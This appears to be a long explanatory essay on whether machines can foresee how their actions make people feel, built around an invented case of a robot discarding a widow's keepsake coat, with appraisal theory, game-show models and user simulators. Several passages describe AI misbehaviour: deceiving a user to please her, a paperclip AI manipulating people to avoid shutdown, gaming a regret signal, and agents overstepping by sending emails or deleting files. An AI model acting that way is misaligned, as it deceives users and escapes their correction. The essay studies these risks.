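# Can machines predict how their actions will make people feel?

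## The question and the terms it needs

An emotional repercussion is a feeling, or a lasting change of attitude, that an action causes in someone, whether or not that person was its target. People try to foresee these effects when they choose the moment for bad news or ask before throwing away someone else's things. Machines now act in homes and offices too. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can foresee these effects, and about whether it would treat people any better if it could.

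In an invented case, a widow tells her household robot to clear the hallway because a new cupboard is coming. The robot bags some newspapers, a broken umbrella and an old coat with a torn lining, and the refuse lorry takes the bags before she gets home. The coat belonged to her late husband and had hung on the same hook since he died. The robot followed its instruction, injured nobody and destroyed nothing with any resale value, but she is grieving and angry, and she never trusts such a machine again.

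The coat robot example has a close real-world parallel. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov said that Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, had deleted about fifteen years of family photographs after he asked it to organise his wife's desktop. According to a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent's script had run a delete command on a folder that it wrongly treated as empty. The AI Incident Database, which lists the event as an allegation, adds that Davidov later recovered the files with help from Apple. Checking the folder would have prevented this mistake, whereas the coat robot correctly identified a worn coat and would have done the same thing after a closer inspection.

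In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) described a case closer to the coat example. A domestic robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge cooks the family cat, because it has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests robot planners on an even closer case, in which a robot must clear a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner lingers over a box of mementos.

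### Three levels of prediction

The coat case contains three forecasting problems, and a machine might manage one and fail at the rest.

The earliest feeling to predict is the owner's when she sees the empty hook. The main obstacle here is missing facts. Vision-language models, which process images together with text, can recognise a coat. But *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cannot reliably infer from an object's appearance who owns it or how that person uses it, and it counts an object's emotional value among the personal facts that a household robot may need. Almost any adult who knew that the husband is dead, that the coat was his and that she kept it there on purpose would guess that she will feel grief and anger, though how strong the grief will be is harder to guess.

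The woman's feelings may also change over the following months. Her grief may fade by the spring, turn into anger at herself for giving the instruction, or become a lasting dislike of machines. Much of this depends on things that have not yet happened when the robot picks up the bag, such as whether the manufacturer apologises or her son finds another of his father's coats. Predicting her first reaction can also mislead a machine about later ones. Winnie Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, warns that models able to predict how a reply will affect a user's emotions may favour replies that please the user immediately but damage their longer-term interests. A robot like that might tell the widow that the coat is at the cleaner's, so that she feels fine that evening.

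The widest problem is predicting how people who never met her, whether on one street or across a country, will come to regard household robots once stories like hers spread. Russell said that one incident like the cooked cat in his example would finish the domestic robot industry. He offered no evidence, but the anger in San Francisco after a Waymo driverless car killed a neighbourhood cat in 2025 shows at least that such stories spread.

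Groups are easier to forecast than individuals when the forecaster's errors about different people are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. If the error about each of *n* people is independent and has variance σ², the error in the forecast of their average has variance σ²/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. But attitudes pass from person to person, so the errors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance becomes σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], which for positive ρ never falls below ρσ², however large the group. A manufacturer with a million robots in service could therefore estimate quite well how many owners will lose something they treasured each year, and still have little idea whether one of those losses will turn the public against its product.

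### Predicting, understanding and caring

People often say that a machine "gets" feelings, and the word runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A machine predicts feelings if its forecasts, made before the event, match what people go on to feel. Anyone can test this by writing down the forecast and checking it afterwards. Prediction differs from recognition, which starts from a face or a voice that already shows the emotion. A robot that reads faces well could detect the widow's grief only after the lorry had gone. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 298 studies, gives some idea of where research effort goes. Of these studies, 32% deal with detecting and interpreting emotional signals, 30% with expressing emotion in text, speech or faces, and 25% with what Zall and colleagues call affective cognition, which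 includes reasoning about the events and mental states that give rise to emotions. Only this last group comes close to prediction, the ability the coat robot lacked.

Saying that a machine understands a feeling is a stronger claim than saying it can predict one, and people mean different things by "understand". At the least, they mean that the machine bases its forecast on the reasons for the feeling and changes the forecast when those reasons change. A robot might have learned from complaint records that owners mind losing old coats. If it had learned only that correlation, it would not revise its forecast on finding out that the widow had put her husband's coat in a charity bag herself the week before, or that he had left her rather than died, whereas a robot that understood the case would. Some philosophers and psychologists go much further and hold that nobody can understand grief without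 a capacity to feel.

Caring, in the sense that matters for conduct, means that the forecast affects what the machine does because the feeling itself counts. A toy formula separates this from prediction. Let a robot choose the action *a* with the highest score

*V*(*a*) − *w* · *D*(*a*),

where *V* is the action's value for the task, *D* is the distress that the robot predicts, and *w* is the weight it gives to distress. Say that a fully cleared hallway is worth 1, that a hallway cleared of everything but the coat is worth 0.95, and that the robot predicts, correctly, a distress of 8 if the coat goes. With *w* at zero the coat goes, for a gain of 0.05. Any *w* above 0.00625 saves it. The forecast is the same in both cases.

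A machine may also predict people's feelings only as a means to some other goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes this in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) with an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips but has to deal with people to get them. It models their reactions and does whatever will make them well disposed towards it. He writes that humans are "just machines with pressable buttons" to such an agent. A robot built that way would try to avoid the widow's anger if that anger might get it switched off, and it could do so equally well by sparing the coat or by letting the cleaner take the blame.

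Penalising the signs of distress does not help much either. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a wish-granting device with a "Regret Button", whose designers have made pressing the button count as a terrible outcome. If a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button, the device has still avoided that outcome.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that a rudimentary form of care might arise as a by-product of learning. An agent that learns to assign value to its own states may represent another agent's states in nearly the same way, and so assign value to those too. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that competent learners distinguish between similar things. For example, an adult who likes tofu does not come to like feta because the two resemble each other. The papers disagree about whether further learning stops the agent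 from extending value to the other's states in this way. The tofu example is persuasive about a mature learner that has every reason to tell the two apart, but less so about one still in training.

### Theory of mind, empathy and human models

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, intends and feels. When the widow said "clear the hallway", she meant everything except the coat, which she had long ago stopped seeing as something that could be in the way. The robot would have needed theory of mind to understand this. Street describes the same failure in an office, where an assistant mistakes a user's complaints about a boss for a wish to resign and sends the resignation email.

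Psychologists divide empathy into two kinds. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, without necessarily sharing it. A house-clearance worker who has emptied hundreds of homes shows it when he sets the coat aside because widows tend to want such things, even if the work stopped moving him years ago. Affective empathy is feeling some of what the other person feels, as a neighbour does when her throat tightens at finding the widow by the empty hook. Yudkowsky instead uses "empathy" only for predicting another mind by using one's own brain as the model, and calls the shared feeling "sympathy". He thinks an AI could do without both, since it could build a separate model of the person without changing its own state.

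That separate model would be a human model, meaning any part of a machine that represents people's preferences, thinking or feelings in order to predict them. The term comes from the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) applies it to models that a system learns from what people say, do or approve of, and to models of other parts of human thinking. A human model can be very crude. The coat robot would have one if it assumed that its owner wants to keep what is in cupboards and discard what is in the way. Kumar and Garrabrant also distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures used as a substitute for it, such as asking for a quick yes or no. If the widow saw a photograph of the tidy hallway, she might well approve it without noticing the hook, and a robot trained on such approvals would learn what looks right to her at a glance.

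Indirect harm reaches people through the reactions of others or through later events. For example, the widow might send the robot back, refuse a replacement, and fall the following winter with nothing in the house to call for help. Or a friend of hers might hear the story and turn down a machine that would have reminded him to take his heart tablets. No one would find either harm by examining only what the robot did that day, because each resulted from someone acting on a feeling.

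### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment is AI research on making systems behave according to human values. From an alignment perspective, the coat robot's problem is that its *w* is zero, though nobody chose that value. Its designers wrote an objective about hallways and left out feelings, which had the same effect as deciding that feelings do not matter. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. One reason, Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that people cannot necessarily put their values and needs into words. The widow could have told the robot to spare her husband's clothes, if she had thought of it, but that rule would not have protected the shopping list in his handwriting.

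If a robot's objective leaves out people's feelings, making the robot more capable does not fix the omission and may make it worse. A more capable robot can search many more ways to clear a hallway, and will find some that do the task slightly better but hurt someone's feelings badly. Nothing in its score rules these out. Even if the robot can infer exactly what its owner meant, that changes its choice only if the objective refers to what she meant.

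Telling a machine which value to put first may not make it act on that value. Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models of the kind that plan for robots on 8,707 household scenes, each with several plausible actions that favour different values. When the value they told the models to prioritise conflicted with the models' usual preferences, the models chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to trouble matching actions to the named value and partly to a tendency to fall back on the default choice, so the models had difficulty with comprehension as well as weighting. However, language models wrote both the scenes and the householders' reactions, from which Han and colleagues derived the value behind each action, so the answer key itself rests on machine predictions of how people would respond.

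### Four views and where they part

One view is that a machine can work out people's feelings from their beliefs and wishes, much as appraisal theory in psychology explains an emotion by how the person evaluates an event. A second is that understanding a person requires feeling, so a system that has never lost anything can at best repeat what bereaved people have said about loss. A third is that too little can be known about any one person, so however intelligent the machine is, its predictions will have a large irreducible error (the error left in the best possible prediction from the information available). A fourth is that machines should ask, like the robot in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* that calls the children's mother before it touches the cat, or should model people's minds as little as possible.

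A person can hold more than one of these at once. They part on the following points:

- whether beliefs and wishes fix an emotion closely enough for a machine to compute it
- whether a system without feelings can know what grief is, or can only sort the words people use about it
- how much of the error in forecasting one person's feelings better data would remove
- whether the attitudes of a public are easier or harder to foresee than the grief of one owner
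- whether asking can replace predicting, when the machine must first guess which of forty objects in a hallway to ask about
- whether concern for others can arise from learning, or enters a machine only if its designers put it there
- whether a machine that predicts feelings well will spare people or manipulate them

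## The view that feelings can be worked out from beliefs and wishes

The argument that machines can predict grief and anger starts from the fact that these feelings have causes. The widow grieves because she has permanently lost something she wanted to keep, and she is angry because the robot took it without asking. A stranger who hears her story can guess both feelings through some process in his brain, and a machine with the same information could in principle run an equivalent process. Critics object that the stranger is drawing on his own losses, which a machine does not have.

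The argument depends on two claims. The first is that a person's beliefs and wishes, together with what happens, determine most of what she will feel. The second is that a machine can find out or infer enough of those beliefs and wishes. The argument can hold even if the machine's forecasts are imperfect. Rebecca Saxe, a neuroscientist at MIT, listed the ingredients of a feeling as "what you wanted, what you expected, what happened, and who saw" in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' 2023 account of her group's work. Research so far supports the first claim better than the second.

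### Appraisal theory

An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event against their wishes and expectations. According to appraisal theories, this evaluation determines the emotion, and the event affects the emotion only through it. Psychologists developed the idea to explain why the same event produces different emotions in different people, or in the same person on different days.

Richard Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation* (1991), ties each emotion to a theme in a person's dealings with the world, such as irrevocable loss for sadness and an offence against oneself or one's own for anger. Klaus Scherer breaks the evaluation into a series of checks on whether the event matters to the person, what will follow from it, whether the person can cope, and whether it fits their standards. Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), sort emotions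 by whether the person is reacting to an event, somebody's action or an object. Anger in their scheme combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of the action that caused it. The scheme is almost like a set of if-then rules, and some programmers have written it into software more or less directly.

Appraisal theorists ask roughly the same questions about any event: whether the person got what they wanted, who caused the event and whether they meant to, whether the person could have changed it, and how likely it seemed. The widow lost something she wanted to keep. A machine took it without malice, she could have saved it with one sentence, and it had never occurred to her that she might lose it. One would expect grief, anger and a good deal of self-reproach from those answers alone.

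*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Scherer and Meuleman that tested how well appraisals predict the emotions people report. A classifier received people's ratings of 25 appraisal variables for 6,000 real-life events and had to pick which of 14 emotions each person had reported. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for blind guessing. Appraisals therefore carry a lot of information about what people say they felt. But the classifier still chose the wrong emotion for about half the events, and it relied on ratings that people had supplied. A robot predicting how its action will make someone feel would have to produce those ratings itself, before the event.

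### From a lottery to a game show

Ordinary people have a working idea of what makes others happy or angry, which researchers call a lay theory of emotion. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, compare it to the intuitive physics that lets someone guess where a thrown baseball will land without knowing Newton's laws. To predict another person's feelings, people judge what the event means for that person. The theory need not be correct, and Ong and colleagues point out that lay ideas about what causes shame, for example, differ between cultures.

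Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman had already tested this with gambles in 2015. Their participants judged how players would feel about the result of a lottery, and three numbers captured the judgements of eight emotions well: the amount won, the prediction error (the amount won minus what the player could expect on average) and the size of that error regardless of sign. For happiness, a formula of this kind looks like

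*happiness* = *c*₀ + *c*₁ · *win* + *c*₂ · *PE* + *c*₃ · |*PE*|.

The last term lets disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises. For a given win, the slope is *c*₂ + *c*₃ when the result beats expectations and *c*₂ − *c*₃ when it falls short, so a negative *c*₃ makes the second slope steeper.

A lottery player makes no decisions and deals with nobody, so the formula predicts the same emotion for every player with the same result and can't account for guilt or betrayal. Houlihan and colleagues wanted to model both, so they used the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk, usually promising each other to be fair, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they take half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. Stealing never pays less than splitting, yet contestants on the real show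 split about half the time, so they must care about something besides the money.

The model of Houlihan and colleagues begins by simulating how a player decides. In the version without an audience, the expected utility of a choice *a* is

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b*) · [*ω*₁ · *ν*(money − *m*) − *ω*₂ · *ν*(lead) − *ω*₃ · *ν*(deficit)],

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible choices *b*, and *p*(*b*) is how likely the player thinks each one is. The three weights *ω* stand for how much he wants money, how much he dislikes ending up ahead of the other player, and how much he dislikes ending up behind. The function *ν* works like a logarithm, so the second $50,000 counts for less than the first, and *m* is the amount he expected to win before he learned the size of the pot. He then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*λ* · *EU*), which means that he usually takes the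 better option but sometimes does not. Because the real show has an audience, the full model adds three more weights for reputation. The simulated player works out what an onlooker would conclude about his values from each choice, and takes that into account as well.

Running this simulation backwards is called inverse planning. After a player splits, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the weights and beliefs that would often produce a split. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all players are fair-minded and split 80% of the time, while the rest are greedy and split 30% of the time. A player who has just split is then fair-minded with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. The real model infers six weights and a belief at once. Human observers who saw a single choice and rated the player's motives drew much the same conclusions as the model. They judged a player who split to be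 less interested in money and more reluctant to take an unfair share than one who stole.

Next the model computes appraisals. It compares the outcome with what the player wanted, what he expected, and what would have happened if he, or his opponent, had chosen differently. For example, a player might split, expecting half the pot, and get nothing because his opponent stole. He would have received half if his opponent had split. If he had stolen too, he would still have received nothing, but so would his opponent, and he would not have been the dupe. The model makes such comparisons for money, fairness and reputation, which gives 19 appraisal numbers for each outcome.

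The remaining step turns those 19 numbers into the strengths of 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues derived the rules for this from people's ratings instead of writing them by hand. They showed 554 online observers eight games each, with a photograph of the player, the size of the pot and both players' choices, and asked how strongly the player would feel each emotion. They then fitted weights linking appraisals to emotions, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. Gratitude, for instance, depended on the opponent having passed up a chance to take the player's money.

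### What the fit measures

To test the model, Houlihan and colleagues invented 20 players, each with a photograph and a line of description such as "Software engineer at Google", and collected ratings from another 1,512 observers. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are identical and lower when their levels differ, even if they rise and fall together. They also disabled parts of the model to see what each contributed.

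| Version of the model | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how a particular player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Without fairness and reputation | 0.663 | 0.116 |

Without inverse planning, the model cannot infer a player's motives from his choice. It then predicts envy, relief and gratitude much less accurately, and cannot predict surprise at all. Without fairness and reputation, it mostly fails to predict guilt, envy and respect, and even gets joy wrong. Observers expected a player who split and took half the pot to be about as happy as one who stole and took twice as much.

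The right-hand column matters more for the coat, because the overall score can stay fairly high without any insight into individuals. Winners generally feel good and losers feel bad. A household robot that knew only such general patterns would correctly predict that most owners do not mind losing a worn coat, but this would not have helped the widow. The whole model could adjust a prediction to one person, while the reduced versions could hardly do it.

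To reach even 0.439, the model needed other observers' ratings of each player's values and expectations. It did not infer for itself that a software engineer would hate being cheated more than a city councillor would. Given a person's wishes and beliefs, it could work out part of how observers would adjust their predictions for that person. The observers also disagreed about many of the players, and the model did better with players they agreed on.

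None of these scores measures whether predictions about feelings were accurate. Houlihan and colleagues modelled what observers expect a player to feel, and they state that they did not test whether the observers were right. They could not have tested this with these data, because an invented player has no feelings to check. A real contestant whom everyone expects to feel guilty might feel delighted. Still, even this limited ability would be useful in a machine, since a robot that could match the expectations of a sensible neighbour would have left the coat on its hook.

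The setting is also far simpler than a home. Two choices and a sum of money completely describe a round of the game, but Houlihan and colleagues concede that the relevant features of most real encounters are much harder to identify. They also left out hope, fear and other feelings about future events. Zall and colleagues' survey lists computing appraisal variables, ambiguous data and scaling as open problems in the field. One way to go beyond a single game is to have a language model write a new model of the person for each situation. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) does this, keeping the inverse planning but letting the language model decide which beliefs, goals and costs to represent.

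### The coat in numbers

The same steps can be worked through for the hallway, with invented figures. Suppose that 2% of the worn coats in people's hallways are keepsakes. The robot has noticed that this is a man's coat in the home of a woman who lives alone, that nobody ever wears it, and that she hung it back on the same hook after the decorators had been. Say that these observations are 30 times likelier if the coat is a keepsake than if it is not. Then

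*P*(keepsake) = (30 × 0.02) / (30 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98) = 0.6 / 1.58 ≈ 0.38.

The observation about the hook is a small piece of inverse planning, since people rarely rehang what they mean to throw out. The factor of 30 may be unreliable, though, if the robot got it by multiplying a factor for each clue. That method assumes the clues are independent given whether the coat is a keepsake, but a brother who stays every winter and leaves his coat behind could explain all of them together.

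Inverse planning can also mislead the robot here. Someone who wanted to keep the coat and was thinking of it would have said so when she asked for the hallway to be cleared. If the robot estimates that a keepsake's owner is only a third as likely to give such a blanket order, the combined factor drops from 30 to 10 and the probability to 0.17. That inference is wrong if she had stopped noticing the coat. A model of a rational planner has to allow for what people forget to think about, or it will treat her not mentioning the coat as consent.

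Even so, the robot does not need to be confident that the coat matters in order to keep it. In the earlier scoring example, where throwing out the coat gained 0.05 and caused a certain distress of 8, the robot kept the coat if the weight *w* on distress was above 0.00625. At a probability of 0.38, the expected distress is about 3 and *w* must exceed 0.016. At 0.17 it must exceed 0.037, and at the bare 2% it must exceed 0.31. The clues about the coat therefore greatly reduce the weight the robot must put on distress before it leaves the coat alone, even though, by its own figures, the coat probably has no special meaning.

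An observer can also infer a person's wish from their emotion, which psychologists call reverse appraisal. If the widow had been at home and had flinched when the robot lifted the coat, and if that reaction were four times as likely for a keepsake as for an ordinary coat, the probability that the coat was a keepsake would have risen from 0.38 to 0.71.

What she feels then depends on more than how much she valued the coat. In a toy version, let *L* be the value she loses, *r* the share of it that a replacement could restore, *e* how far she expected the loss (from 0 to 1) and *b* the share of blame that she puts on someone other than herself. Let

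grief = *L* · (1 − *r*) and anger = *L* · (1 − *e*) · *b*.

| What happens | *L* | *r* | *e* | *b* | Grief | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot throws out her husband's coat | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Moths destroy her husband's coat | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The robot throws out her own new raincoat | 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| The robot names her husband's coat, she agrees, and later she regrets it | 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 |

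In the moth case, she grieves as much as she did in the robot case but has nobody to be angry with. In the raincoat case, she is mostly angry, because a shop can replace the coat. In the last case, she grieves as much as she did in the robot case and mostly blames herself.

Blame is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The widow could blame the robot, the company that made it, the son who talked her into buying it, or herself for not thinking. Whom she blames will determine whom she stops speaking to, and the robot could not work that out from anything about the coat.

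### What a full social model would contain

The calculation took nearly everything about the situation as given. A machine that had to foresee the emotional repercussions of its actions without such help would need a model with at least these parts:

- who is affected, including the son who hoped to have the coat one day
- what each of them believes and wants, such as her belief that the robot would never touch anything of her husband's
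- what things mean to them, for everything in the hallway and not only the coat
- whom they will blame
- how their feelings change with time
- how reactions spread, from her to her friends and perhaps to a newspaper
- how people see the machine itself, since she might forgive a clumsy grandson for what she holds against a robot
- how uncertain each of the other parts is

Mistakes in these parts add up. If a machine got each of the first seven right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all seven right only about 48% of the time. Many decisions don't need all seven, though, so a robot could misjudge the newspapers and still correctly leave the coat alone.

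Representing a feeling as a number, as the toy formulas do, leaves out some of what the list requires. Ong and colleagues give the example of a man whose anger is rated 6 out of 7. The number does not record whom he is angry with, or whether the anger will pass or turn into a lifelong resentment. They propose writing theories of emotion as probabilistic programs, which are code that includes random steps and can represent relations and processes as well as quantities. A program could represent the widow's anger at the manufacturer separately from her anger at herself and let the two fade at different rates, but someone would still have to find out those rates.

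### What user simulators and social world models attempt

Two newer lines of work build parts of such a model. A user simulator is a program that imitates a user, so that developers can test or train an assistant without recruiting people. A social world model predicts how a social situation will change, including changes in what the people in it believe and feel, much as a physical world model predicts where objects will move.

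The most demanding test so far of simulating a single person's beliefs and wishes is probably in *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues trained a language model to describe a person's belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and way of communicating, and then to write the reply the person would write. Their data came from about 26,000 real people doing things such as commenting on news videos, reviewing books and answering emails. Another language model scored how well each simulated reply matched the points in the real one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the simulator averaged 13.2, against 9.5 for the model it was built from, and Wu and colleagues call the task "extremely challenging". Models trained only to imitate people's writing did worst. They matched the tone but often expressed the opposite view.

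The simulator did better when judged by people than on the benchmark. When 111 participants wrote their own replies to a Reddit post and compared them with simulated ones, they gave *HumanLM* an average similarity of 6.5 out of 10. They had answered questions about their values beforehand, which gave the simulator information to use. The benchmark also penalises every missing or superfluous point, whereas a person may be satisfied with a reply that takes the right side for the right reason. In both tests, "emotion" means the emotion expressed in a piece of writing, which may differ from what the writer felt.

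Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoHarbor*, come closer to appraisal theory. Their simulated user seeks emotional support from a chatbot. After every reply, one component updates the user's appraisal of the situation, emotional state and goals, and then another writes the user's next message. They illustrate the need for this with two people whose presentations have gone badly. If both are told not to be too hard on themselves, one may feel encouraged, while the other, a perfectionist, may take this to mean that the mistakes did not matter.

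Ye and colleagues tested the idea with people who talked to chatbots about their own problems and then rated the conversations. Language models acting as judges tried to match 183 of these sets of ratings. With only the transcript, the best judge's scores for improvement in mood correlated at 0.43 with the participants' own. Adding a profile of the person raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding the internal states raised it to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variance. Agreement on some other ratings did not improve, and one judge's agreement on safety fell. This is better evidence for the view than the game-show study in one respect, because the ratings came from the people whose feelings were being judged. But the judge had read the whole conversation, so it was working out how someone had felt, which is easier than predicting how they will feel.

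Some simulators also track the user's feelings over time and how the user sees the machine. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) separates slow-changing facts about a user, such as values and attitude to the assistant, from short-lived ones such as mood, and keeps a history of trust. It describes these as settings of the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind. The simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) writes a private evaluation of the assistant's latest reply before answering, and is trained to make those evaluations match the ones real people give. Both simulators follow a user through a conversation, but the widow's opinion of her robot will form over months in which the two may hardly speak.

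Once several people are involved, the machine has to keep track of who knows what. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite a story as a structured record of the surroundings and of what each character sees, does and thinks. The record can include emotions, but most of their tests concern beliefs, such as where a character thinks an object is after someone has moved it. Adding the record improved scores in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On a test about conversations that people join and leave midway, the share for which OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly rose from 42% to 62%. On a simpler test of false beliefs, o1 already scored 95% without the record. On tests this simple, it looks out of date to say, as Houlihan and colleagues did in 2023, that language models have yet to approach the causal reasoning that people develop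 in childhood.

Zhou and colleagues examined 64 questions that o1 still got wrong when it wrote both the record and the answer. In about 80% of them, o1 had misrepresented the social situation in the record, and in only 8% it had reasoned badly from a sound record. The coat robot likewise reasoned well from a poor description of the situation, "this is an old coat in the way."

Zhou and colleagues also tried a procedure that the robot could have used, called Foresee and Act. An agent proposes an action, a model predicts the next social state, including how others might take the action, and the agent then revises it. In simulated negotiations and similar encounters, this raised most agents' scores by up to 18%, though a few pairings of agent and predictor did no better or got worse. The scores measure how well the agent achieved its own goals, and the other party was also a language model.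 The procedure looks only one step ahead, so it might predict the widow's expression when she comes home, but not how she will feel the following spring. It also works only in text and has no dedicated memory.

A simulator has no information about what things mean to a person unless somebody provides it. *EmoHarbor* gives its simulated users a personality, a history and a problem before the conversation starts. Getting such a profile was most of the difficulty for the coat robot. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) proposes "mental world models" that physical agents would use to predict their users' emotional responses and spot their false beliefs, but a robot with no information about the husband would have little to put into one.

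The spread of reactions may be the least developed part. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls social worlds reflexive, meaning that people's beliefs about the social situation feed back into it. If people think that everyone is turning against household robots, some will turn against them for that reason. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) writes the next state of a group as depending on how every member's mental state evolves, which is hard to compute exactly. If each of forty neighbours can be favourable, neutral or hostile towards robots, the street has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible states. Any practical model has to simplify, for instance by tracking averages, and may then miss the influence of a single neighbour, such as one who writes for the local paper. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) judges that social world modelling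 still lacks the depth of physical world modelling.

The older approach still handles uncertainty better. The model of Houlihan and colleagues produces a probability distribution over what a player may want and feel, so it can represent the ambiguity of a single choice. Zhou and colleagues also define their social world model with probabilities, but in practice a language model generates only one predicted next state. If that state shows the widow hanging her scarf in the new cupboard without a second look, the robot will bag the coat, even if there was a 38% chance that the coat was a keepsake.

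## The view that understanding a person requires feeling

A neighbour who hears about the coat knows at once that the widow is grieving. An appraisal model would compare the event with the widow's wishes and expectations, but the neighbour remembers finding her own mother's reading glasses in a drawer and feels some of what she felt then. Many people think that understanding grief means doing something like this, and that a machine cannot do it because it has never lost anyone.

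People who hold this view may mean that a system without feelings will predict people's feelings badly, that it has no motive to act on its predictions, or that its sympathy has little value to the person who receives it, however apt the words. Much of the view's appeal comes from a philosophical theory about prediction, but its best-known recent defenders mostly argue about motive and the value of sympathy.

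### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people work out what others think and feel. According to one, theory-theory, people infer a person's state from a mostly unspoken theory of psychology, which includes generalisations such as "people treasure what belonged to the dead". The lay theories of emotion that Ong and colleagues describe are of this kind.

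According to simulation theory, which *The rise of simulation theory* traces to the philosopher Robert Gordon, people use their own minds as a model of other people's. The neighbour imagines coming home to an empty hook, lets herself react, and attributes that reaction to the widow, adjusting for the differences between them. She doesn't need general facts about what makes people tick. "We just do the ticking for them," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* puts it. Some philosophers, including Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, think people use both simulation and general facts.

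Brain damage provides some of the better evidence for simulation. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man with damage to the insula and nearby areas who had become poor at recognising disgust in faces and voices. He also reported feeling less disgust than other people in disgusting situations. If he had recognised disgust by using a theory, losing the feeling should not have affected the recognition. But simulation does not seem to require copying the expression. *Affective Facial Expression Processing via Simulation* (Vitale, Williams and colleagues, 2014) cites a patient with paralysis on both sides of the face who recognised facial emotions normally, although she could not copy them.

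Both cases concern recognising an emotion that someone is already showing, which is easier than foreseeing one. And even if people predict feelings by simulation, a machine without feelings might still be able to predict them. Vitale and colleagues wrote a program with the structure that simulation theory describes. It translates another person's expression into an expression of its own, then works back to the internal state that would produce it. That state is a point in a mathematical space, and nothing in the program requires anyone to feel it. To rule machines out, a defender of the view would have to show that feeling contributes something to the prediction that a computed state cannot.

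### What Perry and Montemayor think machines lack

In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon et al., 2024), the psychologist Anat Perry and her colleagues expect AI to do "quite well" at recognising emotional states. But in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Perry argues that once people know a machine wrote the words, they can no longer feel that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. The machine also gives up nothing to produce the words. A friend who listens to a widow for an hour uses time and emotional energy that she could have kept for somebody else, which shows the widow that she matters to her friend. A chatbot's reply doesn't show this, because it would have answered anyone with the same enthusiasm.

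Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) go further in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, calling empathic AI "impossible, immoral, or both". They limit the argument to medical care, where they define empathy as using one's own emotions to imagine what a moment such as a cancer diagnosis is like for a particular patient. They too allow that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but they argue that it lacks emotional resonance and the kind of attention that is guided by a wish to help. In their view, a doctor notices what matters to a patient because she wants to help him, and any help from a machine is accidental because it has no such wish.

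Two features of their argument make it hard to use in support of simulation theory. First, they deny that people empathise by analogy with their own case. The neighbour has to imagine the widow's loss with the details of the widow's life. If she merely imagined losing her own husband, whom she disliked, she would get it wrong. Second, and more surprisingly, they hold that only the recipient of empathy, and not the person giving it, needs a particular inner experience. They say that their objection would therefore apply even to a conscious machine, if it lacked the right motives. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, elsewhere in the paper, that machines cannot empathise because empathy rests on biological experience.

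Their point about accidental help also proves less than they intend. If a robot spares keepsakes in 99 homes out of 100, and changes its decision whenever the evidence about an object changes, its success is not an accident. The objection does apply to a robot that spares the coat only because an angry owner might switch it off, since its interests and hers could conflict the next day. So the argument is about what a machine aims at, and a machine with the wrong aim could still predict her feelings perfectly.

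Montemayor and colleagues do describe one way feeling could improve accuracy. Patients often give a doctor an anxious hint, such as that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor is responding to it. A listener who seems to feel something therefore gets better information. The widow might tell a friend why the coat is still in the hall but never think of telling the robot. However, people may hold back from machines less than this suggests. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

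### Modelling a mind without sharing its feelings

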